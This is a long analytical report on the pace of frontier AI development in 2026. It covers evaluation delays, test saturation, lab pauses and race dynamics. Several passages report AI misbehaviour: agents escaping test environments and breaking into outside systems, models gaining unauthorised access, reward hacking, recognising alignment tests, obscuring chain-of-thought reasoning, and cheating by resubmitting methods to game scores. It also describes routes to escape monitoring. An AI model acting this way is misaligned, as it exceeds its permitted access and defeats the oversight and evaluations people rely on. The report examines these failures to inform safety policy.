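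In 2026, outside reviews took longer than the gaps between models. METR worked on its assessment of research at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, Infobae reports. According to The Indian Express, one unreleased Anthropic model finished training in August or September and another in September or October, so the company probably finished both during the review. METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report found that the report's conclusions on automated research were inadequately supported, but it came out in May, after Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview.

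Reviewers have started to schedule their work independently of model launches. METR (2025) planned periodic assessments of each company as a whole instead of single models. Anthropic publishes its own risk reports every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Reviewers can keep to such a schedule however often companies launch models. But Anthropic launched a full-size model about every five weeks in 2026, and at that rate five could come out between reports six months apart.

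Evaluators permanently embedded in a company could catch more, since they would already have access and know whom to ask. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

### Models outgrow the tests

According to a thread that wunan quoted on the forum LessWrong, all of Anthropic's tests of AI research skill were close to saturation, where a model solves nearly everything in a test. By August 2026, the company's best task-based tests were saturated, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A saturated test can't distinguish a slightly better model from a vastly better one. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence than before.

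Studies with human volunteers can also become less reliable as volunteers grow unwilling to work without AI. METR has been measuring how much AI speeds up programmers, which requires them to do some tasks without it. In a METR (2026) survey, 30 to 50% of the developers in the study said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The study therefore misses many of the tasks on which AI helps most. A replacement study needs a new design, new volunteers and time to collect data, and people may have stopped using the models it tested by the time the results are ready.

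Another weakness of alignment tests, which check whether a model tries to do what people want, is that models can sometimes recognize them. In a November 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor describe having AI agents explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. A model that can spot an alignment test may behave well in it and badly elsewhere. To fix this, testers have to build more convincing tests rather than run the same ones more often, and that takes ingenuity as well as computing power.

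### What the 2026 incidents revealed about oversight

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team had seen models reach the open internet from their closed environment in late May, about six weeks earlier. An alert in June didn't stop the evaluation. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

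OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* finds that the safeguards the company uses on its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe, so it seems to have lacked attention more than technology. Time pressure may explain why nobody followed up on the alert, but a slower release schedule would not by itself have made anyone do so.

Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI for the outside investigation, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, which excluded the missed warnings of May and June. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, such as whether models learned the behaviour in particular training runs. The Decoder reports that METR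 expects a full investigation of root causes to take weeks or months. At the 2026 pace, a developer could train its next model before learning what was wrong with the previous one.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because an outside company had misconfigured a test environment. A critical letter from the office of US Rep. Casar says that the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began checking its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. A company that launches a model every five weeks could release two or three in the time the earliest incident went undetected.

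Faster testing before release would not have been enough either. Anthropic concedes that it found no warning of misbehaviour this severe in its pre-release audits. It has since added tests for such misbehaviour, including one whose task has no permitted solution. But it also says that monitoring becomes harder as models advance, and that alignment and security must mature faster than capabilities.

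Some of the repairs need people more than chips. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. That is a large effort, but the engineers have to learn unfamiliar systems before they can protect them. OpenAI wants safeguards that work as fast as the agents, and says it will slow capability progress when it needs to. Both companies paused some work after the incidents.

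### Pachocki's argument against maximum speed

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". But based on internal results, he strongly expects that companies could sustain the pace until AI systems improve themselves.

Pachocki's argument starts with how developers make these systems. They repeat a simple training step an enormous number of times, and nobody fully understands the result. Training teaches a model how to behave in certain situations, but a more capable model encounters more situations unlike any it was trained on. Researchers have no satisfactory theory that predicts what it will do in these new situations, and Pachocki thinks they are unlikely to find one soon without help from more powerful AI. For now, researchers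 have to watch what models do, so he considers the ability to check alignment methods arguably more important than the methods themselves.

OpenAI's main way of checking is to read a model's chain of thought, its written reasoning. The company rewards the results of this reasoning but tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki gives three reasons why OpenAI can rely on this less and less:

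- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages.
- Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.
- Models can do more without writing any reasoning down.

GPT-6 Astra's strong results without written reasoning support the last point. Pachocki has hopes for other methods, such as monitors that read a model's internal activity directly, but he expects a lack of confidence in monitoring to increasingly hold back AI progress. Developers would be able to ignore that limit, unlike a shortage of chips or money.

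His judgement includes no date or threshold, and outsiders can't see the internal results behind it. He also leads research at a company that is still speeding up. OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday on the day he published the essay (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*).

But other insiders share his worry. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to have one (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Paul Christiano, a co-inventor of reinforcement learning from human feedback and now an OpenAI Foundation board member, goes further than Pachocki. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to slow down later, when it matters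 most (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

### Do new models teach safety lessons?

Pachocki also gives reasons to keep building. He thinks the strongest is defence, because people will need powerful, well-aligned AI to secure computer systems against hostile AI and to invent new kinds of protection. He points out that safety methods have often grown out of capability research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback was key to the first AI assistants, and chain-of-thought monitoring became possible only with reasoning models. He says GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

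Repeated contact with testers also helps. Anthropic says that its continuing work with US and UK government testing bodies has materially improved the security of its systems. A developer that released one model every three years would have fewer chances to find security weaknesses while they were still fairly harmless.

These are good reasons to keep developing models, but they do less to justify hurrying. Developers learn from a new model only if they notice what went wrong, understand it and change the next one. OpenAI's staff noticed something in late May, and the company still had a breach in July.

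Drake Thomas of Anthropic, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, says he would use the extra time from slower development to understand the inside of models much better, investigate individual incidents in depth, give independent auditors plenty of practice, and put great effort into automating alignment research. Auditors can't get years of experience in a few months, though automation might shorten much of the other work.

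### Can AI do the alignment research?

Anthropic has tested this idea. In an earlier experiment, it asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to find better ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. In a broader, more recent study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten known problems, including deception, revealing private information and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

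For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. It then posted the result on a shared forum and tried again. A monitor rejected methods that copied answers from a stronger model or used test data, and a separate check disqualified methods that clearly damaged the trained model's general abilities.

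The score was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that a method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between a model's starting score and the maximum it closed. Training that raises a model from 40 to 85 on a 100-point test closes 45/60, or 75%, of the gap. They combined three to five tests per problem with a geometric mean, so the agents had to improve on every test to score well. A method that closes 90% of the gap on one test and 10% on another gets √(0.9 × 0.1), or 30%, instead of the ordinary average of 50%.

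According to Anthropic, the agents succeeded on all ten problems, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. The leading methods also beat the untrained models on tests the agents had never seen, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with people. They asked 28 safety researchers, with 2.5 years of experience on average, to spend up to eight hours each on a method. The agents' best method outscored the best human idea on all seven problems the researchers worked on, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat it. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. But the researchers had one attempt and never saw a score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, but as support for a division of labour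 in which people choose the tests, agents find promising methods and people refine them.

One trial came closer to real development. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for Anthropic's released version. However, the final score came from the same automated audit that Sonnet 5 had been trying to score better on, and it covered only the ten chosen problems. The result therefore doesn't show that the two versions were almost equally safe overall.

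The agents also needed supervision. They cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by luck. The monitor that caught them was itself Claude Opus 4.8, and Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. An agent that tried harder might manipulate the tests. The blog version of the study was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which fits the evidence better.

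The agents made progress quickly because they got a score after each half-hour of training. Chen and colleagues expect that some more serious failures will appear only when a model works for days, and that alignment may then improve more slowly than capability. With their figures of 150 attempts divided among five agents, each agent makes 30 attempts in a row, which takes 15 hours of training. If each attempt needed another three days of observation, the same search would take about 13 weeks, nearly twice as long as the seven-week gaps in the earlier example.

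A developer could make all 150 attempts at once and finish in three days, but then no agent could learn from an earlier result. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum in a test on sycophancy, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 23% to 17%. The researchers ran each version only once, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Each agent in that test could also still learn from its own earlier attempts, which it couldn't do if all the attempts ran at once.

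## Does competition leave developers free to slow down?

If a leading developer stopped for six weeks, it would use up most of the time that a top model usually stays ahead, but only about a fifth of the average American lead over China. Even a short delay is risky if the first company to build a sufficiently powerful system wins everything. If the contest goes on for years, a company can fall behind and catch up again, as Anthropic has since 2025.

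### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small mathematical model to argue that competition erodes safety. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

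Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more skill matters and the less a team gains by cutting corners.

Suppose two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 know neither their own capability nor each other's, and both choose 80% safety. If one team cuts its safety by a percentage point, its chance of winning rises by about one point. A win is worth 0.8, so the team gains about 0.008. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now slightly riskier, so it loses 0.005. Because the gain is larger, the team reduces its safety, and its rival does the same. Both continue until they reach 50% safety, where the gain and the loss are equal.

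With n teams, the stopping point is s = μ/(e × n), or full safety if that number is above 1. In the two-team example, each team ends up with an expected value of 0.25, but each would have had 0.5 if both had kept full safety. Neither team can reach 0.5 by raising its safety alone, because it would lose too many races.

The next table applies the formulas to a few other cases and gives the chance of disaster:

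| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Half the enmity | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Twice the μ | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams instead of two | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their capabilities. A team that knows it is weak cuts its safety sharply to stay in contention. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams. At maximum enmity, a leader that is 0.2 ahead therefore has a safety level of only 20%. Frontier developers are probably closest to this case because they publish benchmark scores, although rivals know less about their unreleased models. Nobody can measure μ or e for real companies, so the percentages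 only illustrate how the incentives work.

The model assumes that each team chooses its level of safety once, that the first AI ends the race, and that the losers never get another chance. If first place lasted only a few months, winning would be worth less, which would work much like lower enmity and reduce the risk in every column of the table. But a race without an end would also repeat the risk. With a 5% chance of disaster in each round, the chance of at least one disaster in ten rounds is about 40%.

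### What a six-week delay costs

Suppose the leader is three months ahead and stops for six weeks. If a decisive system is close, the leader has given up nearly half its lead. If the contest lasts five years and depends on how well people use AI throughout, it has lost about 2% of the time. A single delay matters little in the longer contest, but repeated delays add up. A company that stopped for six weeks every year, while its rivals never did, would lose its three-month lead in the third year.

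Progress that feeds on itself makes the same delay more expensive. Imagine two companies that follow the same path, one three months behind the other. As AI speeds up their research, the follower stays three months behind, but each month contains more progress. In ECI points:

| Rate of progress | Size of a three-month lead | Lost in a six-week stop | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year (recent trend) | 3.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
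| 28 points a year | 7 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| 140 points a year | 35 | 16 | 19 |

Thirty-five points is roughly the gap between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5, which took more than three years to cover. At that speed, a company three months behind might be unable to match or counter what the leader's systems can do. The lead itself could also grow beyond three months if the leader kept its best models for its own research while the follower had to work with weaker ones. Whether the feedback is strong enough for this is still unsettled.

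A leader loses less by stopping if its followers copy it. Suppose a follower advances only by reproducing what the leader did three months earlier. If the leader stops for six weeks, the follower keeps going at first and closes part of the gap. But three months after the leader stopped, the follower has nothing new to copy and stalls for six weeks, which restores the old gap. Real followers both copy and invent, so a six-week stop should permanently shrink the leader's lead by between zero and six weeks.

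### Sprint, marathon or no finish line?

*Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (Webster, 2025) sorts American opinion on AI and national security into three camps. Sprinters expect human-level AI soon and think the first country to get it will gain a lasting, probably permanent, advantage. They would build giant data centres as fast as possible, keep advanced chips from China and let other defence projects wait. Marathoners expect AI to change one industry after another, so they care more about running models cheaply and widely than about training the best one. Sceptics mainly fear that the United States will build too much.

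Webster recommends the marathon approach because a country can switch from it to a sprint if the evidence changes. He considered human-level AI unlikely in the near term, but he wrote in August 2025, before the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic. By his own reasoning, such evidence should move policymakers somewhat closer to the sprinters' position.

*Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025), from the American security think tank CNAS, makes a similar case for treating the race as a marathon. It argues that AI has no clear endpoint comparable to a moon landing, and that the greatest benefits will go to countries that get new tools into schools, factories and armed forces. CNAS still wants the United States to move with urgency, but on this view a delay at the frontier matters less. For example, a hospital that needs three years to reorganise its work around AI will hardly notice if the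 next model arrives six weeks late.

Sprinters do not necessarily oppose a slowdown either. Webster counts Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk as sprinters. A year later, Altman told reporters that slowing development as models became more capable was in everyone's interest, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Someone who expects a decisive system soon has more reason to fear both losing the race and a mistake by whoever wins it.

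In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the legal scholars Arbel and Tokson (2026) deny that there is a race. They argue that a military lead in AI would be temporary, as leads in weapons technology have usually been, unless the leading country used it to conquer or permanently disable its rival. They also doubt that an economic lead would last, because customers can easily switch between models and often care more about price or reliability than capability.

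The paper claims that advances by leading developers speed up their followers. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it revealed little about its methods, but rivals learned that the approach worked and shifted their own effort to it. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Followers can also copy more directly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

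Some technologies spread much more slowly. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where a few producers have kept their lead for decades. They think AI is different because its advances spread through papers, products and researchers who change jobs. Their reasoning applies better to models than to computing power, which depends on those same chip-printing machines.

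They are less convincing on self-improving AI. They expect diminishing returns and limits on hardware and electricity, and they think rivals would soon catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves. Those limits may well end an acceleration eventually, but until they do, a follower on the same path stays months behind, and the table above shows how much could happen in those months. Their best example of copying also began with a public release, and a company that kept its strongest models to itself would give rivals far less to learn from.

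### How large are the leads?

Four American companies were close together in the ECI scores that Epoch AI published in late May 2026, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro leading at 159.4. The table gives two estimates of how far behind some of the others were. The first divides the gap in points by the trend of 14 points a year. The second is the time between a model's release and the earlier release of the first model, from any developer, to score at least as well.

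| Model | Score | Lag from the point gap | Lag from release dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 2.3 months | none, since it set a record |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 2.7 months | 1.8 months |
| Meta, Muse Spark | 155.1 | 3.6 months | 2.0 months |
| Moonshot AI (China), Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 6.6 months | 5.0 months |

The two columns differ because they compare each model with the field at different dates, and because models come out in separate releases rather than improving continuously. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 prefers to compare smooth trend lines fitted to the data, to avoid depending on one lucky release. The scores are also imprecise. The intervals for GPT-5.5 Pro and Muse Spark overlap, so the four American companies might have been practically level.

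The point-gap estimate implies that a six-week stop would have erased more than half of OpenAI's lead over Google. But OpenAI lost first place to Google and regained it twice in 2025, and Anthropic came from behind to take the lead in June 2026. The leader has changed 17 times since early 2024, which suggests that no lead so far has been permanent. This record doesn't rule out a permanent lead in the future, because most of the changes happened before AI did much of the research.

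The gap between the leading developers may already have widened a little. Claude Fable 5.2 appears to lead GPT-6 Astra by seven points, which equals six months of progress at the trend rate, so a six-week stop would use up about a quarter of that lead. But OpenAI may have a better model that it hasn't released.

Open-weight models are a good test of how fast knowledge spreads, since many of their developers have far fewer chips than the leaders. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, note that their four-month estimate was slightly larger than the three months Epoch AI had found in October 2025. Copying would keep the lag nearly constant as the leaders advance, but so would independent progress along the same path, so the lag alone doesn't show how much these developers copy.

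Estimates of China's lag vary more:

- Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average from 2023 to the end of 2025. The gap ranged from four months to 14, and every record-setting model was American.
- David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, put the American lead at three to six months in 2025, according to Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*.
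- Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index found a gap of only 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models. A percentage like this can't be turned into months without knowing how quickly the scores rise.
- Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, from late November 2026, cites an Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months between Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests that the overall gap could grow to nine.

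Rankings exaggerate changes in the gap between Chinese and American models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 fell from third in the world on Artificial Analysis' index in July to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It fell because several American companies had released better models. Averaged over years, the best estimate of the gap seems to be about seven months, and the gap has not clearly shrunk or grown.

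The next estimates of the American lead may be larger. Tom's Hardware reports that the US government has tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent chips to Chinese companies, and that Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases as a result. American developers have also made distillation harder, though several leading Chinese companies deny that they depend on it. If they do, these defences should widen the American lead. But each week of an American pause would then erase more of that lead, because Chinese developers that could no longer copy American models would keep advancing during the pause.

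If the United States leads China by about seven months and one American company leads the next by two or three, American developers' closest competitors are each other. Acting together, they could therefore slow down by more without being overtaken than any one of them could alone. Amodei accepts this reasoning and argues that if democratic countries slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead.

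In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian objects that nobody has said how large a lead the US would need before slowing down. She asked people in Washington and got no clear answer. Speeding up American AI is one way to widen the lead, so a country that always wants a larger lead first may never slow down. She also thinks Americans overrate some of China's strengths. Arbel and Tokson, for example, point to China's rapid growth in electricity generation as a reason it could catch up. Qian replies that power is of little use without advanced chips and memory, which China lacks. She is probably right for the next year or two, since nobody expects China to close the chip gap that quickly.

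### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic used to promise that it would not train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied a pause whenever the safeguards weren't ready. On 24 February 2026, it replaced that promise with a new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

Anthropic gave competition as its reason. It argued that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. An executive quoted by Semafor saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

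Williams and Freund describe a second reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under the old rules, Anthropic had an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because admitting it could force the company to buy very expensive protections or stop work.

The model of Armstrong and colleagues gives the competitive argument some support. Suppose two teams with μ = 1 know nothing about capabilities, and one of them has no enmity and only wants somebody to succeed safely. If its rival takes no precautions, this team would never win at full safety, so disaster would be certain. Its best choice is 33% safety, which gives a 7% chance of a safe outcome. Against a rival at 50% safety, its best choice is 83%, but this raises the chance of a safe outcome only to 57%, from 56% at full safety. Lowering one's own standards therefore helps much less when the rival is fairly careful. The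 model leaves out the safety research that Anthropic says it could do only at the frontier, and including it would strengthen the company's case.

Williams and Freund were critical of the change at first. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules. They also argue that a real pause would have been a credible warning, because pausing would have hurt the company, and that it might have pushed governments to act. A published report in which the company calls the risk too high but carries on would not have the same effect. They add that a company that blames a lack of coordination should campaign harder for regulation.

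Williams and Freund became more positive about Anthropic's new policy after reading it more closely. The company's old promise to pause was weaker than many people believed, because it contained an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, but a later version let Anthropic lower its protections if a rival was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest account of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also note that the change didn't weaken any safeguards already in place. Anthropic now publishes safety goals and regular risk reports instead, though it largely assesses its own work.

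The new policy still contains two promises to delay, and Anthropic kept the appendix on competitors in the policy's July edition. Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. First, if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. It may end the delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if all competitors with such models can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will delay its own until its protections are at least as good as theirs.

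The first promise resembles the race model's rule that a leader can take only as much time for safety as its lead allows. With rivals usually two or three months behind, Anthropic would seldom have the clear evidence it asks for. Even with the larger lead that Claude Fable 5.2 seems to have, Anthropic would need to know what OpenAI and Google had developed but not yet released. The second promise requires detailed knowledge of every serious rival's safeguards. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether either promise applies.

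## What did the pauses and delays of 2026 change?

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work in 2026, for periods of eleven days to four months. They fixed many security weaknesses in that time, but public measures show no slowdown in releases or capability. Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run could still have an effect, though that effect is unlikely to show in a finished model before 2027. Both companies now want rules that would slow every frontier developer, but the US president and some of the industry oppose them.

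### What stopped, and for how long?

| Slowdown | Dates in 2026 | Length | What stopped | Stated reason | What went on meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos | February to June | About 4 months | Public release | Skill at finding software weaknesses | Use by selected companies |
| OpenAI's first pause | Announced 18 August | 2 weeks, but until 28 August for the largest planned run | RL training of models meant for release | Security after the Hugging Face attack | Preparations to release GPT-6 Astra |
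| Anthropic's paused tests and training | Announced 31 August | Several weeks | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier RL environments | Break-ins by Claude during tests | Other training, and the release of Claude Fable 5.1 |
| OpenAI's second pause | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days | Training, testing and internal use of its most capable models | A research model's escape to the internet | Three model releases |
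| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported 28 September | Replaced by a newer model in November | Planned October release | Unauthorised behaviour | Releases of smaller GPT-6.1 models |
| Anthropic's next pretraining run | November to January | At least 6 weeks | Start of pretraining | Security of the model's weights, and alignment | Research, and the release of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Anthropic's hold on releases | Announced 30 November | Open-ended | General release of new frontier models | Need for better detection of misuse | Sales of existing models |

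NDTV's *OpenAI Says New Model Adept At Making AI Better* reports that Anthropic first gave selected technology companies access to Mythos so that they could repair their software before hackers had a similar tool. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, Anthropic still considered Mythos 5, the same model without those safeguards, too dangerous for the public. Some of the safeguards made Fable 5 less helpful to people building frontier AI. Futurism reports that researchers complained so fiercely that Anthropic quickly adjusted them.

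The US government also delayed some models. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 model family and Work tool* reports that the Commerce Department learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards and barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered many of Anthropic's employees, so the company took both models offline worldwide. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages that summer, following government guidance.

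OpenAI's September pause was its second in three months, according to The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета*. A research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that it restarted RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October.

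Anthropic delayed pretraining its next generation of models because it wanted a higher standard of alignment and security first, according to a passage by Dario Amodei quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei writes that no incident or suspected incident prompted the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

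### What did the companies fix?

During its September pause, OpenAI asked teams of AI agents to break out of its closed research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services, which they could use to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. They also found ways to message agents that were supposed to be isolated from them.

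OpenAI repaired the flaws, cut its research environments off from the internet, and improved its monitoring and its ability to shut agents down. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data, and could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in February without knowing it was dangerous, but did not release a new version until OpenAI contacted them. The pause therefore made some systems outside OpenAI safer too.

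According to OpenAI, the agents found no route to the internet that they could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. This doesn't rule out routes that are harder to exploit. In a separate pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research found a way for agents to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers haven't verified this.

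Anthropic has made broader changes. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to work on alignment, security and monitoring, and is now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. The company has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. It is also replacing some outside software with its own, improving its training data and RL environments, and checking, before it adopts major new training methods, whether they would make models harder to monitor.

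The count of 18,000 doesn't separate serious issues from minor ones, and better security doesn't make a model better aligned. Still, the staff moves may slow Anthropic more than the delay. The staff who moved came mainly from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference, and if they stay in their new jobs, those teams will lose experienced people for much longer than six weeks.

### Did releases or capability slow down?

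A pause in training doesn't stop a company from selling models it has already trained, and OpenAI kept launching models throughout its September pause. OpenAI lists releases of GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September. It then brought GPT-6 to all ChatGPT users on 7 October and released GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October.

The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra left no obvious gap either. OpenAI had released major models in April, July and early September, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares it with GPT-6 Astra on several tests:

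| Test | Type of work | Gain over GPT-6 Astra | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional tasks with many steps | 5.2 points | More than two-thirds of the cost |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Scientific work on a command line | 9 points | More than two-thirds of the cost |
| GDPval v2 (OpenAI's own test) | Long projects in business and design | 6.2 points | 22% of output tokens |

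OpenAI also claims a lead of 5.5 points over Claude Fable 5.2 on the first test, at 5% of the cost. OpenAI chose which results to publish, so they are weaker evidence than an independent index, but they don't suggest that two pauses had left the company short of improvements. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public OpenAI model with a "high" rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI.

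Google released more models than before. It had launched one full-size model between January and mid-August. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, came first on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents. Artificial Analysis found only a small overall gain, but Mowshowitz describes user feedback as remarkably positive.

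Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Fable 5.2 beat the previous ECI record by about seven points, so the best public score rose unusually fast just after the summer's pauses.

The pauses were too short for any effect to show in public scores, so the lack of a visible effect doesn't prove that there was none. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total. Even if it had made no progress during them, it would have lost about one ECI point at the trend rate, which is far less than the uncertainty in a single model's score.

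Models take months to go from pretraining to release, so the models released in the autumn largely reflect decisions made before the pauses. None of them depends on the pretraining run that Anthropic has moved to January.

### How much did slowing down cost?

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, claims that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but gives no figure. OpenAI also complains there that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. It is arguing for standards that would apply to everyone, so it has a reason to emphasise how much the pause hurt it. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI lost only eleven days of training and its customers kept getting new models.

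There is more evidence for Mythos. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding the model back, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Public scores roughly support his claim. Outside estimates put Mythos Preview at about 161 on the ECI. The best public model in February, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 156.6, which would have given Anthropic a lead of nearly four months at the trend rate of improvement. GPT-5.5 Pro reached 159.4 in April and cut the lead to about six weeks.

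These estimates are rough and apply to Anthropic's public lead. Anthropic's staff could still use the model for their own work, so the company gave up sales and attention but probably not much research.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the later delay, but the rise is poor evidence of what investors thought about the delay. The index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forced many funds to buy the shares.

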